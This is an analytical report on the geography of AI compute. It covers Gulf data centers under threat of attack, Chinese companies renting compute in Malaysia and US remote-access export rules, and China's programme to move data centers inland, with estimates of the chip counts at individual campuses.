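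The new plan would keep the first phase where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, but also that it continuously reviews the project's details, which is compatible with what the sources described. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

Spreading the campus across several sites would reduce the damage from any one strike, but The National notes that each additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. The dispersed sites could still run inference for Emirati agencies and businesses, but they would be less attractive for training a frontier model.

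The attacks have not stopped new agreements. The Qatari approval came eight months after the strikes and covers hardware worth tens of billions of dollars. It also came a month after Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centers across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed. On 2 November, OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That deal is weaker evidence of willingness to build, since it is about using AI to run oil production.

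### The debate over hosting in the Gulf

Supporters of Gulf hosting usually cite energy first. The UAE consumed about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which its data centers used about 3. At full load, Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would use nearly three times as much as all those data centers, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. The country does not have that much electricity to spare, so it has to build more generating capacity. One project, financed and due in 2027, combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. State-backed companies are also building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centers.

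The National argues that the UAE's real advantage is coordination, because state-backed bodies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. If this speeds up construction, it would be worth a lot in the Carnegie model, where a year's delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price. But it isn't yet clear that Stargate UAE is being built much faster than the best American projects. Construction began in 2025, after Trump's visit in May, so the first 200 MW will have taken 12 to 19 months if it opens on time. Abilene's first two buildings, which have about the same capacity, took 18 months.

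The second argument is money. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists abundant funding, cheap energy and a strategic location among the advantages the region still has after the strikes. Trump's 2025 tour of the region produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, though such pledges are not the same as spending.

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, presents Stargate UAE as proof that countries can cooperate on AI infrastructure, and he wants the UAE to help countries that cannot build their own models. The arrangement also benefits the US, because the UAE gave up its AI ties with China to get it.

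Critics of hosting compute in the Gulf point to the threat from Iran. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, expects physical attacks on data centers to become more common as AI becomes more important. He also notes that destroying some of a site's chillers can take it offline. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said that expanding further in the Middle East might require missile defence for data centers. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

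Of these three points, only Benaim's is specific to the Gulf. Winter-Levy expects attacks elsewhere too, and McGuire described a cost that a rich government could choose to pay. Still, a developer in Ohio does not have to buy interceptors, and the Gulf sites are within range of a country that has already hit data centers there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue more broadly for building AI infrastructure in democracies, which the Gulf monarchies are not.

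The other objection is that the US could lose control of the chips. American officials once feared that chips sent to the Gulf would be passed on to China, and a host government can seize equipment on its own territory. American ownership protects against diversion to China more than against seizure, because the owner has to obey American law and can keep track of its machines. This may be why two-thirds of Qatar's chips are to go to American-owned sites.

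The Gulf states have their own control problem because their plans depend heavily on one American supplier, Nvidia. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described that dependence as a huge bet in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, though he has since returned.

Losing the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be expensive for its owners but would barely reduce the compute available to American developers. The objections become much more serious if the campus grows to several gigawatts, as planned.

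### Why Chinese companies compute abroad

Chinese companies began moving more of their training abroad in April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Alibaba and ByteDance were among those using data centers in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. Foreign companies owned the sites, and TechSpot notes that the arrangement complied with the letter of the American rules at the time.

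Beijing has pushed in the same direction by telling Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The United States licensed sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, on condition that Chinese buyers use it only inside China. A company that followed both rules could not use a licensed H200 anywhere, but it could rent Nvidia chips from a foreign owner in Malaysia without breaking either rule.

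Chinese chips are an incomplete substitute. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, the main choice of China's largest technology companies in 2026, is designed mainly for inference, and Huawei did not plan to release the training version until the fourth quarter. This helps explain why companies with access to domestic chips still went abroad to train models.

The Institute for Progress expected remote access abroad to supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of the data centers involved in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Given the institute's total of 4.6 million H100e, the region would host about 800,000 H100e if its share of the compute matches its share of the data centers. The institute says this compute is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely reveal who their customers are or how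 much each one uses.

### Johor and DayOne Nusajaya

Much of this demand has gone to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, which offers cheap land, affordable power and good connections to submarine cables. Alibaba Cloud runs three data centers there and three around Kuala Lumpur. Chinese operators have also expanded in Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

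Malaysia's official data center total almost certainly includes a great deal of capacity that does not exist yet. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports a government count of 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, which is more than the 19,600 MW of facility power at all 96 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database.

The largest known AI data center in the region is DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, which Epoch AI puts at 473 MW of IT power. It was the fifth largest in the world on Epoch's list in late November, but Meta's Prometheus has since passed it. Unlike the Gulf campuses, it is already a large source of compute. It could power about 320,000 H100s if it held only those chips. With Abilene's mix of chips, it would have about 585,000 H100e.

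Nobody has publicly established who uses Nusajaya, and Epoch names no user for it or for DayOne's other listed site, at Kempas. The evidence for Chinese customers is circumstantial. DayOne, a landlord based in Singapore, began as the international arm of the Chinese data center operator GDS. The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* attributes the regional data center boom to demand from companies like ByteDance and Alibaba.

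However, DayOne's origins do not show who its tenants are. Its investors now include SoftBank's Vision Fund and the American financier Ken Griffin. American technology companies have also invested along the Strait of Malacca, including Amazon and Oracle ($6 billion each) and Microsoft and Google ($2 billion each), according to iG. Speedmatrix, the only DayOne tenant whose rented capacity is public, rented 18 MW. Even if all of that was at Nusajaya, it would be less than 4% of the site's capacity. Chinese companies are probably important users of Nusajaya, but their share could be anywhere from modest to nearly all of it.

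The uncertainty affects how much of China's compute could be lost at one site. If Chinese companies used all of Nusajaya, the site could account for two-fifths to nearly three-quarters of their estimated compute in Southeast Asia.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's new rule targets this kind of renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any foreign data center that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026),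 or roughly 1.1 MW of IT power. A Chinese tenant could exceed the threshold by renting less than a four-hundredth of Nusajaya's capacity.

The rule counts connected sites together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its work among them. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centers that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

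Under the rule, officials will judge licence applications case by case, and compute used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt. ByteDance could therefore probably keep running TikTok's recommendations in Johor, but its landlord or cloud provider would need a licence before ByteDance could train a large language model there. American companies can still send chips to their own data centers in Malaysia without a licence if they meet reporting requirements.

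On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related companies, including Speedmatrix. DayOne, Speedmatrix's landlord, then told its lenders that it would end Speedmatrix's contracts within 90 days. Malaysia's investment agency was told to warn other operators against serving the blacklisted companies.

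In October, before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that the foreign share of China's compute would rise to 31% by the end of 2027. The share will now probably be lower unless Washington grants many licences or Chinese companies find landlords willing to conceal them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Those disclosures would show how much compute is in Johor but not, by themselves, who is renting it.

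## China's policy of moving data centers inland, and how far it has worked

China's national programme Eastern Data, Western Computing steers data centers towards designated regions. Several are inland, where land and electricity are cheaper than in the big coastal cities. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian think tank, calls the programme China's fourth national transfer project, after three that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

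The idea of moving data centers inland came partly from the provinces. The Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* traces it to Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the southwest. Li Zhanshu, a provincial leader who later became Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed the Gui'an development zone there in 2011, and the central government approved it in 2014. China Telecom also began building near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in 2011, and Alibaba opened a large data center in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, in 2016. All three places later became part of the national programme, so not everything built there is a result of the programme.

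### Eight hubs and ten clusters

Four central agencies, led by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, set out the programme in the *Computing Hub Implementation Plan* (2021). The government launched construction in February 2022, with eight broad regions, called hubs, and ten building zones within them, called clusters.

| Hub | Clusters | Setting |
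|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Borders Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Outskirts of Shanghai; a city in Anhui that serves the delta |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Inland, in two very large cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Remote southwest |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Near Hohhot |
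| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote northwest |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Remote northwest |

Only the last four hubs are remote, and they contain four of the ten clusters. The other six are in or near the country's largest urban regions. Even a remote site can be fairly close to a major city. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has become one of the programme's main construction sites, is about 350 km northwest of Beijing, roughly the distance from New York to Washington. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* puts the journey at under two hours by high-speed train.

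The 2021 plan divides work among these places by how quickly users need a response. Data centers inside cities should keep one-way delay within 10 milliseconds and handle jobs such as high-frequency trading and connected vehicles. Clusters outside the cities are allowed up to 20 milliseconds, which is enough for video calls, telemedicine and AI inference. The four remote hubs should give priority to work that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup storage.

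Distance alone rules out few places under these limits. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so the 350 km from Ulanqab to Beijing adds less than 2 milliseconds. Actual routes are longer, sometimes much longer. Hanso reports that data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou, then southeast to Xi'an, before heading for the coast.

The 2021 plan does not mention AI training, which was a small part of computing at the time. Training suits the remote hubs because no user is waiting for a reply, and Chinese policy now includes it among the work that should move inland. The programme has also spread beyond its eight hubs. A Chongqing government plan of June 2026 supports building clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips in Xinjiang, in the far west, for companies in Chongqing to use.

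### Targets and permits

The NDRC's *Special Action Plan for Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centres* (2024) set the most detailed targets, to be met by the end of 2025. New data centers in the hubs were to have a PUE of 1.2 or less, and the national average was to fall below 1.5. A site with a PUE of 1.2 uses a fifth less electricity than one at 1.5 for the same computing. The 1.2 target is easier to reach in the northern hubs because the weather is cooler.

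New data centers in the hubs were also to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, and in March 2025 officials said they wanted to raise the share further, according to Huanqiu's *推动算力电力协同* (2025). Operators can comply either by connecting directly to a renewable plant or by buying green energy certificates, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg report from September 2026. An operator that buys certificates pays for renewable power generated elsewhere, so it can meet the rule even if its own electricity comes from a coal plant.

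Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that the government also wanted the hubs to receive more than 60% of all new computing capacity by the end of 2025. But the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so China could have met the target without moving any servers west.

Beijing has also tried to prevent overbuilding. Under the 2024 action plan, a city whose existing data centers have filled less than half their racks should not, in principle, plan new clusters or large data centers. More recently, according to research by BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, the central government has begun to require national approval before construction of a large project can start. The Star's article on this rule does not give the project size above which approval is required or name the agency that grants it.

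China may invest far more in computing hubs than it has so far. Direct investment in the eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, and total investment, including the money this attracted, exceeded 200 billion yuan. In June 2026, Interfax's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров* cited a Bloomberg report that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of computing hubs. Under the plan, state telecom companies would run most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the chips and other technology. The plan was at an early stage and could change.

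### Computing as a customer for surplus wind and solar

Western China often produces more wind and solar power than local customers can use or power lines can carry away. Grid operators then tell some plants to cut their output, a practice called curtailment. A data center beside the plants could buy power that would otherwise be wasted.

When the programme began in 2022, an official, Sun Wei, said it would help the west use its green energy close to where it was generated, according to China Daily. The energy plan for 2026–2030, released in June 2026, makes the link between data centers and clean energy much more explicit. Ma (2026) notes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the previous five-year plan listed data centers under "new infrastructure", while the new one refers to "computing power" and treats it as a source of electricity demand that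 planners should match with clean supply.

The policy's main new tool is the "green direct connection", a dedicated line from a wind or solar plant to its customer that bypasses the public grid. The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026) reports that the government will encourage such lines for data centers and for exporters that need to prove their power is green. A separate renewable energy plan that followed in July requires developers, for the first time, to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

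Ma points out that the largest clusters are in regions with the highest curtailment, especially Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. He also suggests that Beijing wants data centers to use clean energy equipment that China now exports, because those exports have angered other countries.

Data centers can probably absorb only a little of China's surplus solar panel production. BNEF expects their electricity use to grow by 151% to 329 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an increase of about 198 terawatt-hours. China exported around 236 GW of solar panels in 2024. If panels produce 15% of their rated output on average, those exports would generate about 310 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole increase. Data centers also need power at night and on still days, so they cannot run on surplus wind and solar alone.

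### Whether protection from attack was a motive

There is little evidence that China's policy of moving data centers inland was meant to protect them from attack. The published reasons for the policy, called Eastern Data, Western Computing, are energy, climate, land and regional development. CGTN's *China plans to build 8 national computing hubs* (2022), a state broadcaster's account of the launch, also emphasises renewable energy and efficiency. China has moved industry inland for protection before, however. In the "Third Front" campaign of the 1960s, Mao's government built factories in the interior because it feared war.

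The 2021 plan lists security among its principles, but this refers to the security of networks, cloud platforms and data. The measures it proposes include encryption and systems to detect leaks of sensitive information. The plan never mentions military attack, and it designates hubs around Shanghai and Guangzhou. A government worried mainly about attack from the sea would be unlikely to put hubs there.

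Ningxia aims to become a "strategic data disaster-recovery base", according to a 2025 plan from the city of Yinchuan. This is the closest the inland policy comes to having a protective purpose. A distant backup could survive an attack on the coast, but backups are usually kept in case of floods or fires. It would also preserve only data, not the capacity to train AI models.

Evidence from military sources is weaker still. Hanso cites an article on a Chinese military website about using generative AI in combat, and infers that the programme's computing power might one day support such operations, but that wouldn't explain why the data centers were put inland. Neither Hanso nor the Jamestown Foundation examines what Chinese military writers have said about where data centers should be, so there may still be a military motive that the civilian plans leave out.

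### Where the capacity is now and where it is going

Two analyses from the summer and autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about whether the policy has worked. In July, *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick for ChinaTalk, argued that China had mostly moved data centers to the outskirts of its rich eastern cities. Its main evidence is a 2025 ranking of provinces by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The top ten, in order, are Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia contain remote hubs, and seven of the other eight are in the east.

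In September, BNEF found that more than half of China's planned data center capacity was in the north and northwest, including Inner Mongolia. It expects this region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established hubs by 2028, and says the region could have a third of the country's live capacity (computing equipment in active use) by 2030.

These findings are compatible because CAICT ranked what already exists, while BNEF counted mostly what developers plan to build. BNEF describes the region's operating fleet as much smaller, and expects national capacity to more than double in five years. If the north and northwest have a sixth of live capacity today and get half of the new capacity as the national total doubles, their share would rise to a third. On BNEF's forecast, about two-thirds of China's capacity would still be elsewhere in 2030, and some planned projects will never open.

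The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Hebei ranks first, and Irene and Nick treat it as an extension of Beijing. But Hebei contains Zhangjiakou, one of the ten official clusters, so its rank is partly an intended result of the policy. The policy has moved data centers out of the largest cities more successfully than it has moved them west. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with some major cities losing new data centers to towns and counties.

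Another limitation of the ranking is that CAICT's data cover data centers in general, although Irene and Nick present it as showing where China's chips are. AI accounts for most of the capacity at Inner Mongolia's two main sites, according to official figures from August 2026 reported in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Horinger has 150,000 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), of which 143,000 are for AI. Ulanqab has 172,000, of which more than 95% are for AI. Ordinary servers probably make up more of the capacity around the eastern cities. If so, a ranking of all data centers understates Inner Mongolia's share of AI compute.

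The official figures do not specify a numerical precision. If they are for 16-bit, which is common for AI, Horinger and Ulanqab together have about 310,000 H100e, since an H100 performs just under one petaflop at that precision. That would be around 15% of China's total, which is roughly 2 million H100e if China has a tenth of a world stock of 20 million. The true share could be quite different, since the official figures are peak ratings and the estimate of the world stock is older.

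The same adjustment may not help the other western hubs. A Chinese industry newspaper cited by Irene and Nick reported in March 2026 that some of them still had mainly general-purpose computing capacity. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Gansu and Ningxia had attracted less investment than places that had data centers before the program. Growth in AI compute therefore seems to be concentrated in Inner Mongolia, where companies including DeepSeek and Z.ai are building sites of a gigawatt or more.

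### Whether cheap electricity matters

Irene and Nick also argue that the economic case for moving west was weak from the start. The NDRC justified the programme by saying that electricity can account for 70% of a data center's operating costs. According to a promotional release from Hohhot, China Mobile's AI data center there paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses.

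But operating costs exclude the building and the chips. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity accounts for only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW AI data center over three years. On that estimate, halving the price of electricity would cut the total by about 2.5%. A remote site could easily lose that much through slower repairs or a shortage of engineers. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 survey that found that 87.5% of China's data center workers were in the north, east and south of the country, although "North China" normally includes Inner Mongolia, so the figure may include workers at some inland sites.

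The argument is persuasive about the price of electricity but less so about its availability. BNEF ranks the Yangtze River Delta as the most competitive region today, but expects energy-use quotas and high prices to restrict its growth. In some parts of China, grid connections now take longer to build than the data centers. As in the Carnegie model of American sites, delay may matter more than price. A Chinese company that cannot get permission to use another 500 MW near Shanghai may go to Ulanqab even if power there is barely cheaper.

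### Empty racks and idle chips

Some of the western data centers have struggled to find customers, and many western data centers were storing files rather than computing. In May 2025, a Beijing telecommunications association found that the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were using only 34–41% of their racks, according to Hanso. If those rates applied to the whole of each city, all three would have been below 50%, the level under which the 2024 action plan discourages new building. Yet Qingyang had planned to double its computing capacity during 2025.

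Network charges are one reason for the low demand. A private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can account for 75% of the cost of some jobs. At that speed, moving a petabyte of video would take about three months, while moving 10 terabytes of text would take less than a day. The charges should therefore deter companies with huge archives more than those training language models. Moving software can also be difficult, because a program written for one data center's chips and operating system may not run at another.

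Irene and Nick cite an even worse case from a state newspaper, an AI data center more than 20 km outside a western city. It had filled less than half of its racks, and its servers were running at under 30% of capacity, so it was doing less than 15% of the work it could have done with full racks and fully used servers. It still cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate.

A cluster with 40% of its racks in use may have wasted money on buildings without leaving any AI compute idle, because empty racks contain no chips. Only the server-use figure indicates that chips were idle, and it comes from a single site.

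This evidence is also becoming outdated, because most of it dates from 2025 or earlier and demand has since grown enormously. According to official figures, China's daily use of AI models rose from about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 1,000 data centers in China with a total capacity of over 24 GW, and call it "lazy" to assume they are empty. The article introduces a database that its publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells, but the objection is reasonable. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, which makes any national vacancy rate hard to trust.

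Local governments have begun to adapt. Zhongwei now rewards developers only after they have found customers and installed equipment, so they no longer profit from building empty data centers. The wider benefits to the host provinces remain doubtful. Guizhou's economy has grown an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. The construction has also left it with one of the heaviest debt burdens of any province.

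## What is known and unknown about where China's AI compute sits

Outside researchers have published compute estimates for only a few Chinese AI campuses. The table covers the best documented ones and two gigawatt-scale projects. Figures for the first three sites come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (all 2026). For those sites, "likely" and "speculative" are Epoch's labels, and "confirmed" means Epoch names the company without a caveat. In the other rows, the labels reflect how firm the press reports are.

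| Site | Location | Chip owner | Main user | IT power (MW) | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin | Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | ByteDance (speculative) | ByteDance (speculative) | 221 | 123,000 | Operating and growing |
| Huawei Horinger | Hohhot, Inner Mongolia | Huawei (confirmed) | Unknown | 170 | 81,000 | Operating and growing |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba (confirmed) | Alibaba (likely) | 169 | 32,000 | Operating |
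| Huawei Wuhu | Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei (likely) | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Partly open |
| Z.ai project | Undisclosed | Z.ai (likely) | Z.ai (likely) | About 1,000 when full | Unclear | Reported as powered up |
| DeepSeek project | Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | DeepSeek (likely) | DeepSeek (likely) | About 1,000 when full | None yet | First part due late 2027 or early 2028 |

VNET Bayin, Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100 equivalents, less than a sixth of what Epoch AI now estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis. More than half of the 236,000 are at VNET Bayin, where who owns the chips is a guess. VNET, which rents out data center space, has described the campus as designed for large language models, including training. That would suit ByteDance, but also several other Chinese companies.

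Huawei's Wuhu campus serves the cities of the Yangtze River Delta. Gizmochina (2025) reports that in April 2025 Huawei launched a supernode there, a set of racks wired together to work as one computer. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an account of Epoch's research, puts the campus at about 151,000 H100e by December 2027, more than VNET Bayin has today. Chang and Li's *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* describes the Wuhu hub as a joint operation of Huawei and China's three state telecom companies, so Huawei may not own every chip there.

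DeepSeek has not confirmed its planned project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The company plans to build part of the capacity and lease the rest from other providers (Rambler's *DeepSeek построит гигантский дата-центр во Внутренней Монголии*). TechNode (2026) reports that it wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for inference, and that the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make them. Epoch's per-chip figures for the same model at Horinger imply that 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100e and draw about 280 MW. The order, one of the largest known for Huawei chips, would therefore fill less than a third of the site and supply roughly as much compute as Horinger has now.

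Z.ai has reportedly powered up a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips, but the building is probably far from full. Filling it would take between 480,000 and 670,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which points out that China can put up a gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Z.ai is among the companies building in Inner Mongolia, but it is unclear whether this data center is there.

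### From satellite image to chip count at Horinger

Epoch has published more of its analysis for Horinger than for any other Chinese site. Huawei announced the project, so nobody had to find it independently. Crews began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Epoch counts only the west and south zones, because the buildings in the north zone never received the heavy cooling equipment that AI chips need.

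Next, Epoch works out which buildings are running by looking for a finished structure and turning fans on the cooling towers. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves a coloured smear in the image. Building 1 met both conditions in June 2025. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane was still over it and the towers were giving off no water vapour, so Epoch did not count it. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 followed in August.

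Epoch then counts and measures the cooling units to estimate how much heat they can remove, which limits how much power the computers can use. According to Xataka, this method gives 286 MW for four buildings, of which three are operating and one, Building 2, is nearly ready. Epoch compared this estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW).

A completed building can still have empty racks, so Epoch multiplies capacity by about 76%, the rack occupancy reported for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. This reduces the 286 MW to about 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch projects once Building 2 opens. The adjusted figure for the three buildings already running is 170 MW. The adjusted total also fits the substation's 304 MW supply better, since at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 that supply could support about 220 to 250 MW of computing,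 less than the full 286 MW.

Epoch's last step is to convert power into a chip count. It infers the chip models from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation, and estimates that there are about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. That is about 1,500 watts per chip including supporting equipment, close to the figure for an H100. Huawei says a 910C has 76% of an H100's performance (the same figure as the occupancy rate, by coincidence), so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs add very little.

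The photographs are good evidence that three buildings are running and roughly when they started. They are much weaker evidence for the estimate of 81,000 H100e, because they don't show how many racks are full or which chips are in them. The type of chip is a fairly safe guess because the site belongs to Huawei, China's main chip designer. The occupancy rate is less safe because it describes the whole development zone, and Huawei's halls could be fuller or emptier. Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e if the halls were completely full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

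### How much the type of chip matters

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same IT power, but Epoch estimates that Zhangbei has only two-fifths of Horinger's compute. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that Alibaba filled Zhangbei with Nvidia's weaker H20 chips.

That assumption can be checked against ChinaTalk's estimate that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, each worth about 0.15 H100e. Zhangbei would need roughly 214,000 of them, or one in seven. Alibaba is large enough for this to be possible, but half of the site seems to have opened only in January 2026, nine months after the sales that ChinaTalk counts had ended. If the campus held 910Cs instead, it would have around 82,000 H100e. The H20's low rating understates what Zhangbei could do with those chips at inference, where ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100.

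Epoch's estimate for VNET Bayin may instead be too high. It assumes the site uses 910Cs, which implies about 162,000 of them. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output of 910Cs at 653,000, so this one rented campus would have taken about a quarter of the year's supply. If the site used H20s, its compute would be about 42,000 H100e rather than 123,000. Epoch's timeline for the site also mentions no deduction for empty racks, and Epoch credits the 910C with about 15% more compute per megawatt there than at Horinger.

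These alternatives would put the three campuses' total between about 155,000 and 286,000 H100e. That range is wide for the sites, but even its high end is well below a fifth of the roughly 2 million H100e inside China. Analysts make national estimates by counting chips sold, made and smuggled, so those estimates don't depend on these guesses.

### Smuggled chips and the Xinjiang plans

Smuggling is the largest known source of error in the national total. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but the top of its range is 1.6 million. The top figure would raise the total compute in China by nearly half, or almost a million H100e, while the bottom figure would lower it by about 370,000.

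ChinaTalk's median is lower, at about 450,000 over two years. For 2024, it uses the estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose range runs from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a simulation with a median of 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk expected smuggling to grow that year because buyers wanted Nvidia's new B200, worth about 2.5 H100s each, and could no longer buy the H20 legally. Its estimate for legal purchases is more precise, at 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales.

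Smuggled chips also skew the picture of where China's AI compute is located, because their owners have good reason not to disclose them. Running 660,000 H100s would take only about 970 MW, which the owners could split among many ordinary-looking data halls.

A 2025 Bloomberg investigation seemed to find where some of them would go. Companies planned 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai in the far west, that would use more than 115,000 of Nvidia's restricted Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Local authorities had approved construction. If all the chips had arrived, the sites would have nearly as much compute as VNET Bayin.

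No public follow-up appears to show how many of the 39 sites opened or which chips they received. An approval is evidence that somebody intended to build, but a developer can name restricted chips in an application without having a supplier. The sites are therefore worth investigating, but they don't justify adding 115,000 H100e to any total. If smugglers did supply the chips, the smuggling estimates already include them.

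Legal imports could soon matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would provide about 3 million H100e, more than doubling the compute now in the country. Washington has accepted licence applications since January, but the orders were still unresolved according to ChinaTalk's April estimate, and Beijing's rule against using Nvidia hardware in China makes them less likely to go through.

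### Small sites, missing permits and unknown tenants

Most of China's compute could be at sites too small for anyone to have studied. Strider Technologies, a business intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, counted over 250 AI data centers in China. If the roughly 1.8 million H100e outside the three campuses were spread evenly among 250 sites, each would have about 7,000, which would need only about 15 MW with Huawei's 910Cs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute that its database misses.

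Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba and China Telecom opened a site in this range in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. It became known because the companies announced it. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* finds that more than 30 cities are developing AI compute centers, with the most advanced in the largest and richest cities. An AI hall in Shanghai or Shenzhen is harder to spot than a new campus on the Inner Mongolian grassland, so researchers may have found a larger share of the remote compute than of the urban compute.

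In the United States, air permit applications often list a data center's generators and owner, and sometimes include blueprints. Such documents are scarcer in China, but Epoch dated the completion of Horinger's Building 2 from a local government notice, and Rambler mentions an independent database of local permits in which more than a dozen companies have declared projects in Ulanqab. World Journal's *DeepSeek大數據中心 倚重華為最先進AI晶片* puts everything operating or planned there by June 2026 at about 12.5 GW. VNET Bayin's 221 MW is less than 2% of that. Missing permits barely affect estimates of the compute in China today, but they make forecasts poor because outsiders can't tell which planned projects developers will build.

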